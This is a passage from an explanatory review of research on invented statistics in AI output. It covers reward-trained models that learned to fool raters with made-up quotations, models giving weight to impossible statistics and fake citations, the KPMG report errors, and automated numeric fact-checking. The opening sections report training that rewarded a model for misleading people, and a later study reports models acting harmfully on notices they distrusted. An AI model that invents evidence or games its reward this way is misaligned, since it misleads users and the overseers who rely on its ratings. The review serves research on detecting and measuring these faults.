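The model in training received only the start of each passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model has to guess, and it can raise its score only by making the guess sound better. When the team reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

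The open-access example fits this account because the genuine quotation comes from the start of the chapter, the part the model would have seen.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. Llama-2-7B cannot process such long texts, so they used Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50 percent.

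This result does not show that the missing passages caused all of the original problem. When the team reran the original setup, accuracy fell as the training score rose. When they removed the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to stop the fall. In their summary, the team attributes the problem entirely to the missing information, but this test does not support that conclusion.

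The new prompts may matter for invented evidence in particular. Unlike the original training, they warned the model that a checker would mark any quotation that did not match the passage. They also told the reward model not to trust such quotations.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether their retrained models would have fooled raters less. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model. They found that the programming experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but think the experiment provides little evidence about how often or how strongly this happens in practice.

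The original researchers replied that they had deliberately made the reward models flawed, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They still consider the deception unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so. They also said that shortening long texts is common in training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full passages even if the largest laboratories can.

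The paper does not explain any of this. Its appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the passage, but readers could easily miss why this matters. The reward models also had less information than the people they were supposed to imitate. The raters in the final test had the passage, and the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model could at least see whether quotations were genuine.

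The missing passage is less unusual when a chatbot gives a figure without a source, because neither the rater nor the reward model has a text to check it against. A reward model may have learned some facts from its training text, but probably not how many independent cafés a city has. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to training on reading questions, where developers can supply the passage, but it may be a better guide to how training affects the use of unsourced figures.

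The human results also do not depend on how the model learned to write its arguments. Raters who had the passage and were paid more for correct decisions still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary preference training would produce such a model.

### Specific details and length

Raters may prefer arguments with specific details, or they may prefer longer ones. The argument in the open-access example gained both quotations and length after preference training, growing from about 105 words to about 180. Length may also explain the high usefulness scores of résumés with invented achievements, because that study did not hold it constant.

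No published study appears to have measured whether raters or reward models favour unsupported details when length is held constant, but research on length suggests how such a preference could develop. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several features, including length, that often accompany good answers but don't make them good. If developers correct for length alone, training can push the model towards the other features. Unsupported detail could be one of these, although the paper does not test it directly.

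The same paper cites research by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on training with rubrics, which score a reply against a list of criteria. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Longer replies to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria, but not more of those that require something to be absent. An invented percentage could satisfy a criterion such as "supports its claims with data" if nobody checks the source. A criterion such as "contains no unsupported figures" would penalise it, but criteria of that kind carried less than a tenth of the weight.

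*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of the excess reward that a model gains in training is associated with length. The paper calls this excess "rent". The method compares replies to the same prompt from three training runs at the same stage, and measures how rent changes with the logarithm of length. Then

share associated with length = (slope × increase in average log length) ÷ excess rent

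Suppose the slope is 0.5, the average reply grows from 200 to 330 words, and the excess rent is 1. The natural logarithm of length rises by 0.5. Length therefore accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or a quarter of the excess. The rest could come from confidence, flattery, unsupported details or something else.

Correcting for length before training would not solve this, because the length-related excess appears only once training has changed the replies. On replies from before the reward training, the reward model's score and the more trusted "gold" score it is compared with change with length at almost the same rate. For one Llama-based reward model, the slopes differed by only 0.004.

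The researchers also compare the average rent of replies that show a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy, with that of replies that do not. The same comparison between replies of equal length with and without unsupported figures would show whether a reward model favours the invented detail itself.

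## Language models that accept impossible statistics

Language models summarise reports, weigh conflicting sources and score other models' output, so a number that one model invents can become another model's evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how six models treat impossible statistics.

### Four sources that disagree

In each trial, a model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own best estimate. The sources were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party. The quantity was customer retention at a company seeking investment, revenue per dollar of advertising, or the share of a county's population with an infection.

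The analyst's claim came in six versions. In the investment thread they looked like this:

| Version | What the analyst gives besides the estimate of 75 percent |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing but a mention of "my churn model" |
| Sound method only | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 72–78 |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03 and p = 0.0000001 |
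| Misapplied method only | Technical terms that do not fit the task |
| Misapplied method with a statistic | The same terms, with R² = 0.89 |

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4. They also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst, and ran more than a million trials.

They measured how closely a model followed the analyst with the Source Preference Index (SPI):

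SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources. An answer equal to the consensus scores 0, and one equal to the analyst's figure scores 1. Suppose the analyst gives 75 percent and the other sources give 45, 48 and 45, so the consensus is 46. An answer of 65 then scores (65 − 46) / (75 − 46) = 19/29, or about 0.66.

The company is fictional, so no estimate is correct and a high score is not an error in itself. The test is whether impossible statistics change the model's estimate as much as valid ones do.

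### Why the numbers are impossible

The uncertainty of a percentage depends on the size of the sample. For a retention rate of 75 percent among 2,400 accounts, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points.

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it should run from about 73.3 to 76.7, a span of 3.5 points. The analyst's interval spans 0.06 points, which is 58 times too narrow. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval that narrow would need about 8 million accounts.

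The flaw in the marketing thread is much harder to see. The analyst compares 14 regional markets and reports p = 0.00003, which is impossible for a permutation test but close to what an ordinary t-test would give. A permutation test, which the analyst never mentions, compares the real split of the markets with all the other possible splits. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 markets into two groups of seven, so the p-value cannot be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. With seven markets in each group, a t-test based on the confidence interval in the same message would give about 0.00004 against a break-even return.

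In the public health thread, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, compared with 0.71 in the valid version. Pradhan and Goley say that noise in both measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75, and they put the highest published value at about 0.87. A reader would have to know the field to object to the 0.97. Of the three flaws, the narrow interval is the only one a reader could find by doing arithmetic on the message itself.

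### How much influence the impossible numbers gained

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding impossible statistics to a sound method raised the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones. Estimates worked back from the published averages put a bare claim at about 0.11 on the SPI and a sound method with valid statistics at about 0.56. Most of that rise, roughly 0.28, came from the description of the method, and the valid statistics added 0.17. Impossible statistics used instead of valid ones added about 0.12.

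The analyst gained very little from the misapplied methods, so technical language alone was not enough. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest also had almost no effect, changing the score by 0.018.

The 74 percent figure combines three domains that gave very different results. Pradhan and Goley also report the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on the estimate, where 25 percent means equal weight. Averaged over the six models, the shares are:

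| Domain | Bare claim | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 23 percent | 42 percent | 60 percent | 47 percent |
| Marketing | 39 percent | 64 percent | 77 percent | 79 percent |
| Public health | 37 percent | 65 percent | 74 percent | 79 percent |

In the investment domain, the impossible interval raised the analyst's share only about 30 percent as much as the valid one did. For Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the share was the same as with no statistics. In the other two domains, the impossible figures did slightly better than the valid ones. A model that does not recognise the flaw would naturally respond this way, since a smaller p-value and a higher correlation normally indicate stronger evidence.

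These shares include threads where other sources agreed with the analyst, so they are not directly comparable with the 74 percent. But they cast doubt on the claim in the paper's summary that impossible confidence intervals receive the same weight as valid ones.

A separate test asked the models which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. In the investment thread, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 94 percent of the time when the message gave only a sound method and 98 percent with the valid interval, but the impossible interval lowered this to 52 percent. In the marketing thread, it chose the analyst every time in all three cases.

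### Questioning a number and using it anyway

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's claim alone, with instructions to act as a statistical reviewer and look for problems. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones. The researchers therefore counted only the reviews that identified the specific flaw:

| Model | Narrow interval (investment) | Low p-value (marketing) | High correlation (public health) |
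|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 percent | 15 percent | 96 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 percent | 7 percent | 97 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 percent | 0 percent | 84 percent |
| Qwen3 32B | 95 percent | 1 percent | 93 percent |
| OLMo 3.1 | 97 percent | 0 percent | 75 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 percent | 23 percent | 20 percent |

The low scores in marketing may be due more to the claim than to the models, because the p-value is impossible only for a test that the message does not mention.

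In the full thread, models raised the problem far less often. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the narrow interval in 29 percent of its written reasoning, Haiku 4.5 in 24 percent and Opus 4.5 in 15 percent. When they did question it, Sonnet still endorsed the analyst in 48 percent of cases, Haiku in 77 percent and Opus in 65 percent. In one thread, the analyst claimed 49 percent retention while the others averaged about 82 percent. Sonnet wrote that the interval "seems unrealistically precise for retention data", but gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52 to 55 percent, an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91.

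These rates are rough. A model judge, Haiku 4.5, labelled the reasoning, and one of the researchers independently labelled 100 samples. The judge found questioning in 21 samples and the researcher in 24, but only 13 samples were the same. Some of the cases counted as endorsement despite doubt may therefore have contained no doubt.

The comparison also changed both the task and the number of sources. The model given only the analyst's claim had to review it, while the model given the whole thread had to produce an estimate. The drop in detection could come from the new task as much as from the extra sources. Asking for a review of the whole thread, or for an estimate based on the claim alone, would separate the two effects.

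Models can also act on information they have rated untrustworthy. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate false notices about things like payments and schedules, then respond to a user's request using simulated tools. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had rated 3 or lower on a seven-point scale. Much of this was compliance with the user's request. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to deal with it, the overall rate of harmful action on distrusted notices fell from 67 to 27 percent.

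### Prompts to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions for the thread. The first told the models to think critically and made no meaningful difference. The second told them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third and most detailed was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. The researchers call the checklist unrealistic because its writer has to know the flaws in advance.

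They conclude that prompting produced general suspicion and did not help models tell good statistics from bad. Trust in valid statistics did fall in several models, but the scores for the checklist show some discrimination too:

| Model | Impossible statistics, no prompt | Valid statistics, no prompt | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
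| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. Sonnet 4.5 also relied much less on valid evidence, while Qwen and OLMo relied more on the analyst whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

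The simpler instruction to verify the statistics lowered the score for both kinds of statistics in every model. It widened the gap between them substantially only for Opus 4.5, from 0.01 to 0.20. The instruction might therefore be of some use with a strong model, but it could also lead a model to ignore a correct source.

Kanaan and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they warned models about misleading notices. The warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut correct actions on genuine notices from 89 to 48 percent.

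### What the models represent internally

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from those activations. If a probe trained on investment threads also works on public health threads, the model probably represents that property in a general way. Pradhan and Goley scored their probes from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

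They trained probes on Qwen and OLMo to distinguish sound from misapplied methods, and valid from impossible statistics. On a different domain, the method probes scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, while the statistics probes scored only 0.52 and 0.56. The models appear to represent whether a method suits the task, but not whether the numbers are possible, at least in a form that carries over between domains.

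The researchers also argue that the model has a signal for valid numbers when it is given a claim alone, but not when the claim is in the thread. They report average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 for claims given alone. However, their calculation counts a probe that is always wrong as always right, on the grounds that it still separates the two groups. Without this adjustment, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained on public health claims misclassified every investment claim. They may have learned to recognise something other than validity, such as larger numbers or extra digits.

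Some of the signal also remains in the thread. A probe trained and tested within the investment domain separated impossible from valid intervals almost perfectly in OLMo (0.995). The probe may be detecting only the extra decimal places, but the model still had information that distinguished the two kinds of interval.

To see what drove the estimates, Pradhan and Goley scrambled the analyst's text inside Qwen and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The pattern of recovery was nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. They also found no part of the model that pushed the estimate back towards the consensus when the statistics were impossible.

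Preference training does not seem to have created this weakness in OLMo, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The SPI gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 both before and after preference training. It rose to only 0.06 after further training on problems with checkable answers.

### Whether people would notice

Pradhan and Goley write that precise figures stop impressing people when they are recognisably impossible, but still impress models. They tested no people, and the research they cite on precise numbers does not show that people respond this way. *Show Me the Numbers* compared answers such as 2,611 and 2,600 miles, neither of which is impossible. In the closest earlier result, people found a cancer risk slightly less believable when it included decimals, but those figures were unreasonably exact, not impossible for a stated sample.

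The paper's own introduction cites evidence against this, a 2012 study by Eriksson in which meaningless equations made research seem better to non-experts. To reject the interval of 74.97–75.03, a reader has to know roughly how much uncertainty 2,400 accounts leave, and many would not. A fair comparison would give people the same threads and the same request for an estimate.

People also find other kinds of fabricated evidence credible. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write false claims and supporting evidence, such as invented expert statements. One part of their system criticised each piece of evidence, and another rewrote it to remove obvious conflicts with known facts. Human experts judged 89.5 percent of the evidence credible, with an average rating of 3.79 out of 5. In a separate evaluation, GPT-5 gave it an average of 4.10.

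After the seven models in the study saw the evidence, their belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93 percent. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's belief rose from 1.94 to 3.91 out of 5. Evidence from an earlier method, without the repeated rewriting, lowered its belief slightly, from 1.94 to 1.72, so GPT-5 did not accept everything that supported a claim. The experts rated the evidence, not their own belief in the claims, so the study cannot show whether people would have changed their minds less than the models did.

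Expert reviewers also miss invented references. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 cited sources that do not exist, although three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. The reviewers may not have checked the references, so this does not show how well they detect fake ones when they look.

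### Model judges and fake references

A judge that has the evidence can check each claim against it, as the judge of the rewritten résumés did with their claim sheets, but many model judges see only the answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such judges on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, the wrong answer used academic language and fabricated citations, while the correct one sounded casual or unsure.

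Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 79 percent of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71 percent and Gemma 4 26B in 51 percent, which is about chance. In another 500 pairs from the same set of questions, the wrong answers sounded certain but cited nothing, and the three judges were right 99, 92 and 93 percent of the time, so a confident tone alone does not explain the errors.

A warning about fake citations raised the judges' accuracy to 91, 83 and 75 percent. But the warning also said that casual answers could be correct, and in this test the casual answer was always correct. A judge could have scored 100 percent by rejecting every answer with a citation. The test included no correct answers with genuine references, so it cannot show whether the warned judges would have rejected those.

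Asking the judge to review its own decision for bias corrected 28 of the 106 pairs that Opus 4.6 got wrong, compared with 62 for the warning. The judge typically recognised in its review that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still found the decision unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Models in the message threads similarly questioned an interval and then relied on the analyst.

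A fabricated citation can make a model more or less likely to accept a false claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations and tested seven models. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim increased errors in every model, by 3 to 22 percentage points. With false claims, it increased errors in three models but reduced them by about 7 to 14 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

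Those three models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. The citation probably made them more likely to reject any claim it accompanied, which reduces errors on false claims but increases them on true ones. An earlier test on older models had the opposite result for false claims. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), a randomly chosen fake citation raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 24 to 64 percent.

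The judge in that earlier test could not look up sources. Mao and colleagues had told it to assess the claim and not the citation when it could not verify the source, so it could approve an invented attribution and still follow its instructions. It passed a statement that credited the Wall Street Journal with reporting where a basketball team plays. The fact about the team was correct, but the newspaper had published no such article.

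Real citations can also influence model judges that cannot open the cited sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions, controlling for length and several other features. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the diversity of cited sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human raters, who could open the sources, and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four model judges. Developers who train on such judgments may reward the appearance of diverse sources more than people would.

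### A model judge and two human raters

Kanaan and colleagues also measured how closely a language model's credibility ratings match people's. GPT-4o-mini scored thousands of AI-written news-style passages for how credible an average reader would find them. Two people then rated 180 of the passages from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's scores.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the average human rating was only 0.22. The raters gave the same rating to 46 percent of passages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.44. Their disagreement lowers the correlation with the judge, but not enough to explain why it is so low. The average of two raters who correlate at 0.44 has a reliability of 2 × 0.44 / (1 + 0.44), or about 0.61. Dividing 0.22 by the square root of 0.61 gives about 0.28, an estimate of the judge's correlation with perfectly consistent human ratings.

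The two people agreed much more when they compared passages side by side, making the same choice in 174 of 200 pairs. In 46 of those 174 pairs, the judge had accepted one passage for the study and rejected the other. The people preferred the accepted passage in 29 of the 46 (63 percent), which could be due to chance. This is an imperfect test of credibility because the judge also had to decide whether people would share each passage, and most rejections were because it decided they would not.

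The researchers had asked for misinformation, but annotators who checked 150 of the accepted passages classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as clearly false. The weak agreement therefore mostly concerns how trustworthy true or unverifiable text seems. All eight misleading passages resulted from a fabricated statistic that the researchers had introduced through a prompt. The judge had accepted all eight, but it was told to assess how believable they were and whether people would share them, not whether they were accurate.

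## Checking figures against sources

A model judge given only an answer cannot check whether the figures in it have a source. Somebody has to open the source and compare the figures. This check would have caught many of the errors in an October 2025 report by the consulting firm KPMG on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

A KPMG report described how organisations around the world were using AI agents to serve customers. The bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the Financial Times that the report's account of their AI use was wrong, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, a KPMG spokesperson says that the firm is reviewing how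 the report came to be published and expects staff to verify AI content. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed how much of the report AI wrote.

*Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, examined all 45 of the report's citations. It found that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to match with any source. The count of five is generous, because GPTZero's own notes list a wrong author for one of them and a wrong year for two others.

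GPTZero also judged whether each source supported the claim it was attached to. Its two lists combine as follows:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Source not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A faulty citation and an unsupported claim are separate problems. Eleven altered citations led to a source that backed the claim, while only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully backed it. These judgments come from a company with a product to sell, but the organisations' denials are consistent with them, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors.

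GPTZero queried figures in only two places. One was the number of people using Doctolib, a medical booking service, which seemed to be a real figure from 2022. Most of the disputed claims were about what an organisation's software does. For example, the report said that the East Japan Railway Company used AI agents to predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI.

The other claim, credited to "KPMG research", was that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority". KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71 percent. City AM presents this as a contradiction, but the survey asked about "a top investment priority". An executive can have several top priorities and only one that comes first, so both figures could be right. GPTZero accepts that there may be an explanation. It did not establish that any figure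 in the report was invented, though it did not check every claim and may have missed some that were.

News stories repeated the 55 percent figure anyway, and chatbots now cite the report. Anyone who searches for evidence for the figure may find several pages that give the same number because they all copied it from KPMG.

### The steps of an automated check

In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot for its Bing search engine that gave wrong figures when it summarised the clothing company Gap's results for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2022. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, compared the summary with Gap's announcement and published the errors within a week.

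One of the errors was an "operating margin of 5.9%", which the summary described as adjusted for one-off costs. An automated check of that claim would go like this:

1. **Extract the claim.** The program separates "Gap's adjusted operating margin was 5.9 percent" from the rest of the sentence, which also gives a figure for earnings per share.
2. **Fix its terms.** The quantity is operating profit without one-off items. The unit is a percentage of net sales, the date is the quarter ending in October 2022, and the population is the whole company, not one of its brands.
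3. **Retrieve evidence.** The best source is the results announcement that Gap filed with the US securities regulator.
4. **Compare within a tolerance.** A figure of 5.9 percent, rounded to one decimal place, covers anything from 5.85 to 5.95. Gap reported 3.9.
5. **Return a verdict.** The possible verdicts are supported, contradicted and insufficient evidence. Here the claim is contradicted.

The same procedure gives these results for four of the figures:

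| Claim | Bing's summary | Gap's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4 percent | 38.7 percent (37.4 percent before adjustment) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9 percent | 3.9 percent (4.6 percent before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales outlook | growth in the low double digits for the full year | a possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |

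A program that only searched the announcement for matching digits would have passed the gross margin, because 37.4 percent appears there. But 37.4 percent is the unadjusted margin, and the generated text calls it "adjusted". Gap had written off $53 million on its Yeezy clothing line, about 1.3 percent of its $4.04 billion in sales, and leaving out that cost raises the margin to 38.7 percent. The generated operating margin and earnings per share match neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted figures.

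The sales outlook is harder to check because the two statements cover different periods. A checker would also need to know that Gap's sales over the first nine months were about 6 percent lower than a year earlier. Full-year growth of more than 10 percent would then have required a huge rise in fourth-quarter sales, but Gap was expecting a decline that quarter.

Models still make mistakes when they summarise a document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026, on which the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5 to 19.2 percent. Those rates cover errors of every kind, not only wrong numbers.

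### Where a check can go wrong

Finding the numbers in a text is fairly easy. V, Setty and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, describe a program that looks for number words and the noun phrases around them, with extra rules to ignore phrases such as "the one and only" and names such as "Covid-19". On a sample of 1,000 English claims, it was right 95 percent of the time. Such a program would overlook "the most thoughtful training programme in the industry" because the phrase contains no number.

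A single sentence can also need several checks. In one example from V and colleagues, a speaker says that discretionary spending rose in two years by more than 20 percent excluding the government's stimulus package and by more than 80 percent including it. To check this, a program has to determine separately whether spending rose, by how much, and what each total includes.

Whether a figure passes a check can depend on how much rounding the checker allows. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* treats "6 percent" as an error when the Philippine economy grew by 5.7 percent. Under the rounding rule in the Gap example, "6 percent" covers everything from 5.5 to 6.5, so the claim would pass, but it would fail if the figures had to match to within a tenth of a percentage point. A tolerance that strict flags honest rounding, while a loose one lets through errors that matter, such as a growth rate half a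 point too high.

A model given the right figure may still not use it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* cites an experiment in which researchers changed a drug dosage in the text they gave a model, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to another value. The correction might have been sensible in that case, but a system meant to report a document's figures should not replace them.

Checking an invented figure against its source often leads to a verdict of "insufficient evidence" rather than "contradicted". If Bing had written that 62 percent of Gap's customers prefer to shop in person, nothing in the company's filing would have refuted it. A checker that can only mark claims true or false must either approve such a figure or call it false without grounds.

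### Looking up statistics in databases

Many official figures are not written out in any document, so a checker has to calculate them from raw data. In *ClaimDB* (2026), a set of test claims, each claim depends on an average of 11 tables and 4.5 million records. This is far more than a language model can read at once, so the model has to write a database query.

*Thucy* (2025) describes a system that uses four models to check claims against source data. One summarises the available data, another works out how the tables are organised, and a third writes and runs the queries. The fourth coordinates the others and gives the verdict together with the query behind it, so a reader who doubts the verdict can rerun the query. The paper's example is a claim Seattle's city attorney made about crime, which anyone can compare with the city's published police records.

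Models can also fetch statistics before they write. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) tested this with Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics. When the models received the relevant data first, about 99 percent of the numbers they cited were accurate, but 6 to 20 percent of their conclusions were wrong or went beyond the data. Errors included leaving a country out of a top five where it belonged and inferring from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

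The high accuracy also applied only to the 24 to 29 percent of questions that the models answered with statistics from Data Commons. Missing datasets accounted for about four in ten failures, and faulty queries for most of the others. A developer who reports only the 99 percent accuracy figure would leave out what the model does when the database lacks the relevant data, which is when it is most likely to guess.

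These results come from 2024 models, and Google has since made the data easier to access. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced a standard connection for AI agents, intended partly to reduce hallucinations. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, announced a version that developers can use without running the software on their own machines.

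A generated report can misstate a figure even when the database query behind it is correct. For *DataSTORM* (2026), a system that writes reports from large databases, one of its developers checked 50 numerical claims by hand. The query was right for the question in 47 cases, and the developer was unsure about the other three. Of the 50 claims, 43 stated the query's result accurately, five misstated it and two were unclear. The sample is small, so the true share of misstated figures could plausibly be from 4 to 21 percent. Still, the check suggests that a checker should compare the written number with the query's result as well as checking the query.

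### Accuracy on numerical claims

The main public test of numerical fact-checking began with *QuanTemp* (V and Anand, 2024), a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. CheckThat!, an annual competition, then used these claims and added others in Spanish and Arabic. Programs receive a claim and possible evidence, and must answer "true", "false" or "conflicting". According to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), "conflicting" covers evidence that is ambiguous, contradictory or only partly supportive.

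The competition scores programs by macro-F1, the average of a program's F1 scores for each verdict. F1 combines how often the program is right when it gives a verdict with the share of claims deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives every verdict equal weight, however rare it is.

In 2026 the organisers changed the task. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) explain in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that entrants now receive several attempts by GPT-4o-mini to reason about each claim. Entrants must rank the attempts by how well they lead to the right verdict, then give their own verdict. Sinha and Shrestha (2026) report one entry's results in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*.

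| Test | Result | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp, 2024 | Best baseline | 58.32 | – | – |
| CheckThat! 2025 | Best entry | 59.54 | 50.34 | 96.15 |
| CheckThat! 2026 | Sinha and Shrestha | 58.98 | – | 84.85 |

The Arabic scores are much higher partly because those tests had no "conflicting" claims. In English, the best 2025 entry beat the earlier baseline by about one point, which was not statistically significant. The lowest-ranked entry scored 25.57, the same score a program would get by answering "false" every time.

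"Conflicting" is the hardest verdict. Sinha and Shrestha's main method scored 88.77 on false claims and 72.42 on true ones, but only 12.74 on conflicting ones. Those scores average 57.98, but the paper gives 58.98, so one of the four numbers is probably a misprint. The discrepancy matters because a simpler method based on matching words and numbers scored 58.78. If the average is the misprint, the simpler method gave slightly better verdicts.

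Splitting claims into parts lowered the main method's score to 55.79. Sinha and Shrestha conclude that splitting adds noise. Their training method may also have lowered the score, because it gave each part the verdict on the whole claim. If a politician correctly says that unemployment fell but exaggerates by how much, the program is trained to treat "unemployment fell" as false.

These scores are an uncertain guide to how well a checker would catch figures that a model invented. The claims come from people, and fact-checkers tend to pick suspicious ones, so 62 percent of those in the 2025 English test were false. About a quarter of the English claims concern dates and times, not quantities. The possible verdicts also don't include insufficient evidence, which is the most likely result for an invented statistic. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*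 (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) provides relevant evidence for every claim. This makes it easier to test how well a program searches, but it makes the test less like cases where no evidence exists.

The scores also don't show what the strongest current models can do, because many of the 2025 entries used small models or GPT-4o-mini. Sinha and Shrestha's best English results came from a model with 7 billion parameters.

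### Factual precision and F1@K

A long answer contains many claims, so researchers often combine the verdicts into one score. One such score, factual precision, is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised this measure in *FActScore*, which breaks a text into short statements and looks for support for each one. If the evidence supports 16 of an answer's 20 checked claims, its precision is 0.80.

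Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that states one well-known fact scores 1.00. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore added a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. They choose a number K, the count of supported claims that a reader would want, and calculate

recall = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

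With K = 64, the answer with 16 supported claims has a recall of 16/64, or 0.25. Its F1@64 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.25 / 1.05, or about 0.38.

The choice of K has a large effect on the score. With K = 16, the same answer would have full recall and an F1 of 0.89. With K = 64, a much longer answer with 60 supported claims out of 100 has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.73. That F1 is almost twice the shorter answer's at the same K, although the longer answer contains 40 unsupported claims instead of four. Someone who wants a detailed overview may accept that, but precision matters more to someone who will copy a single figure into a budget.

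### Claims that drop out of the score

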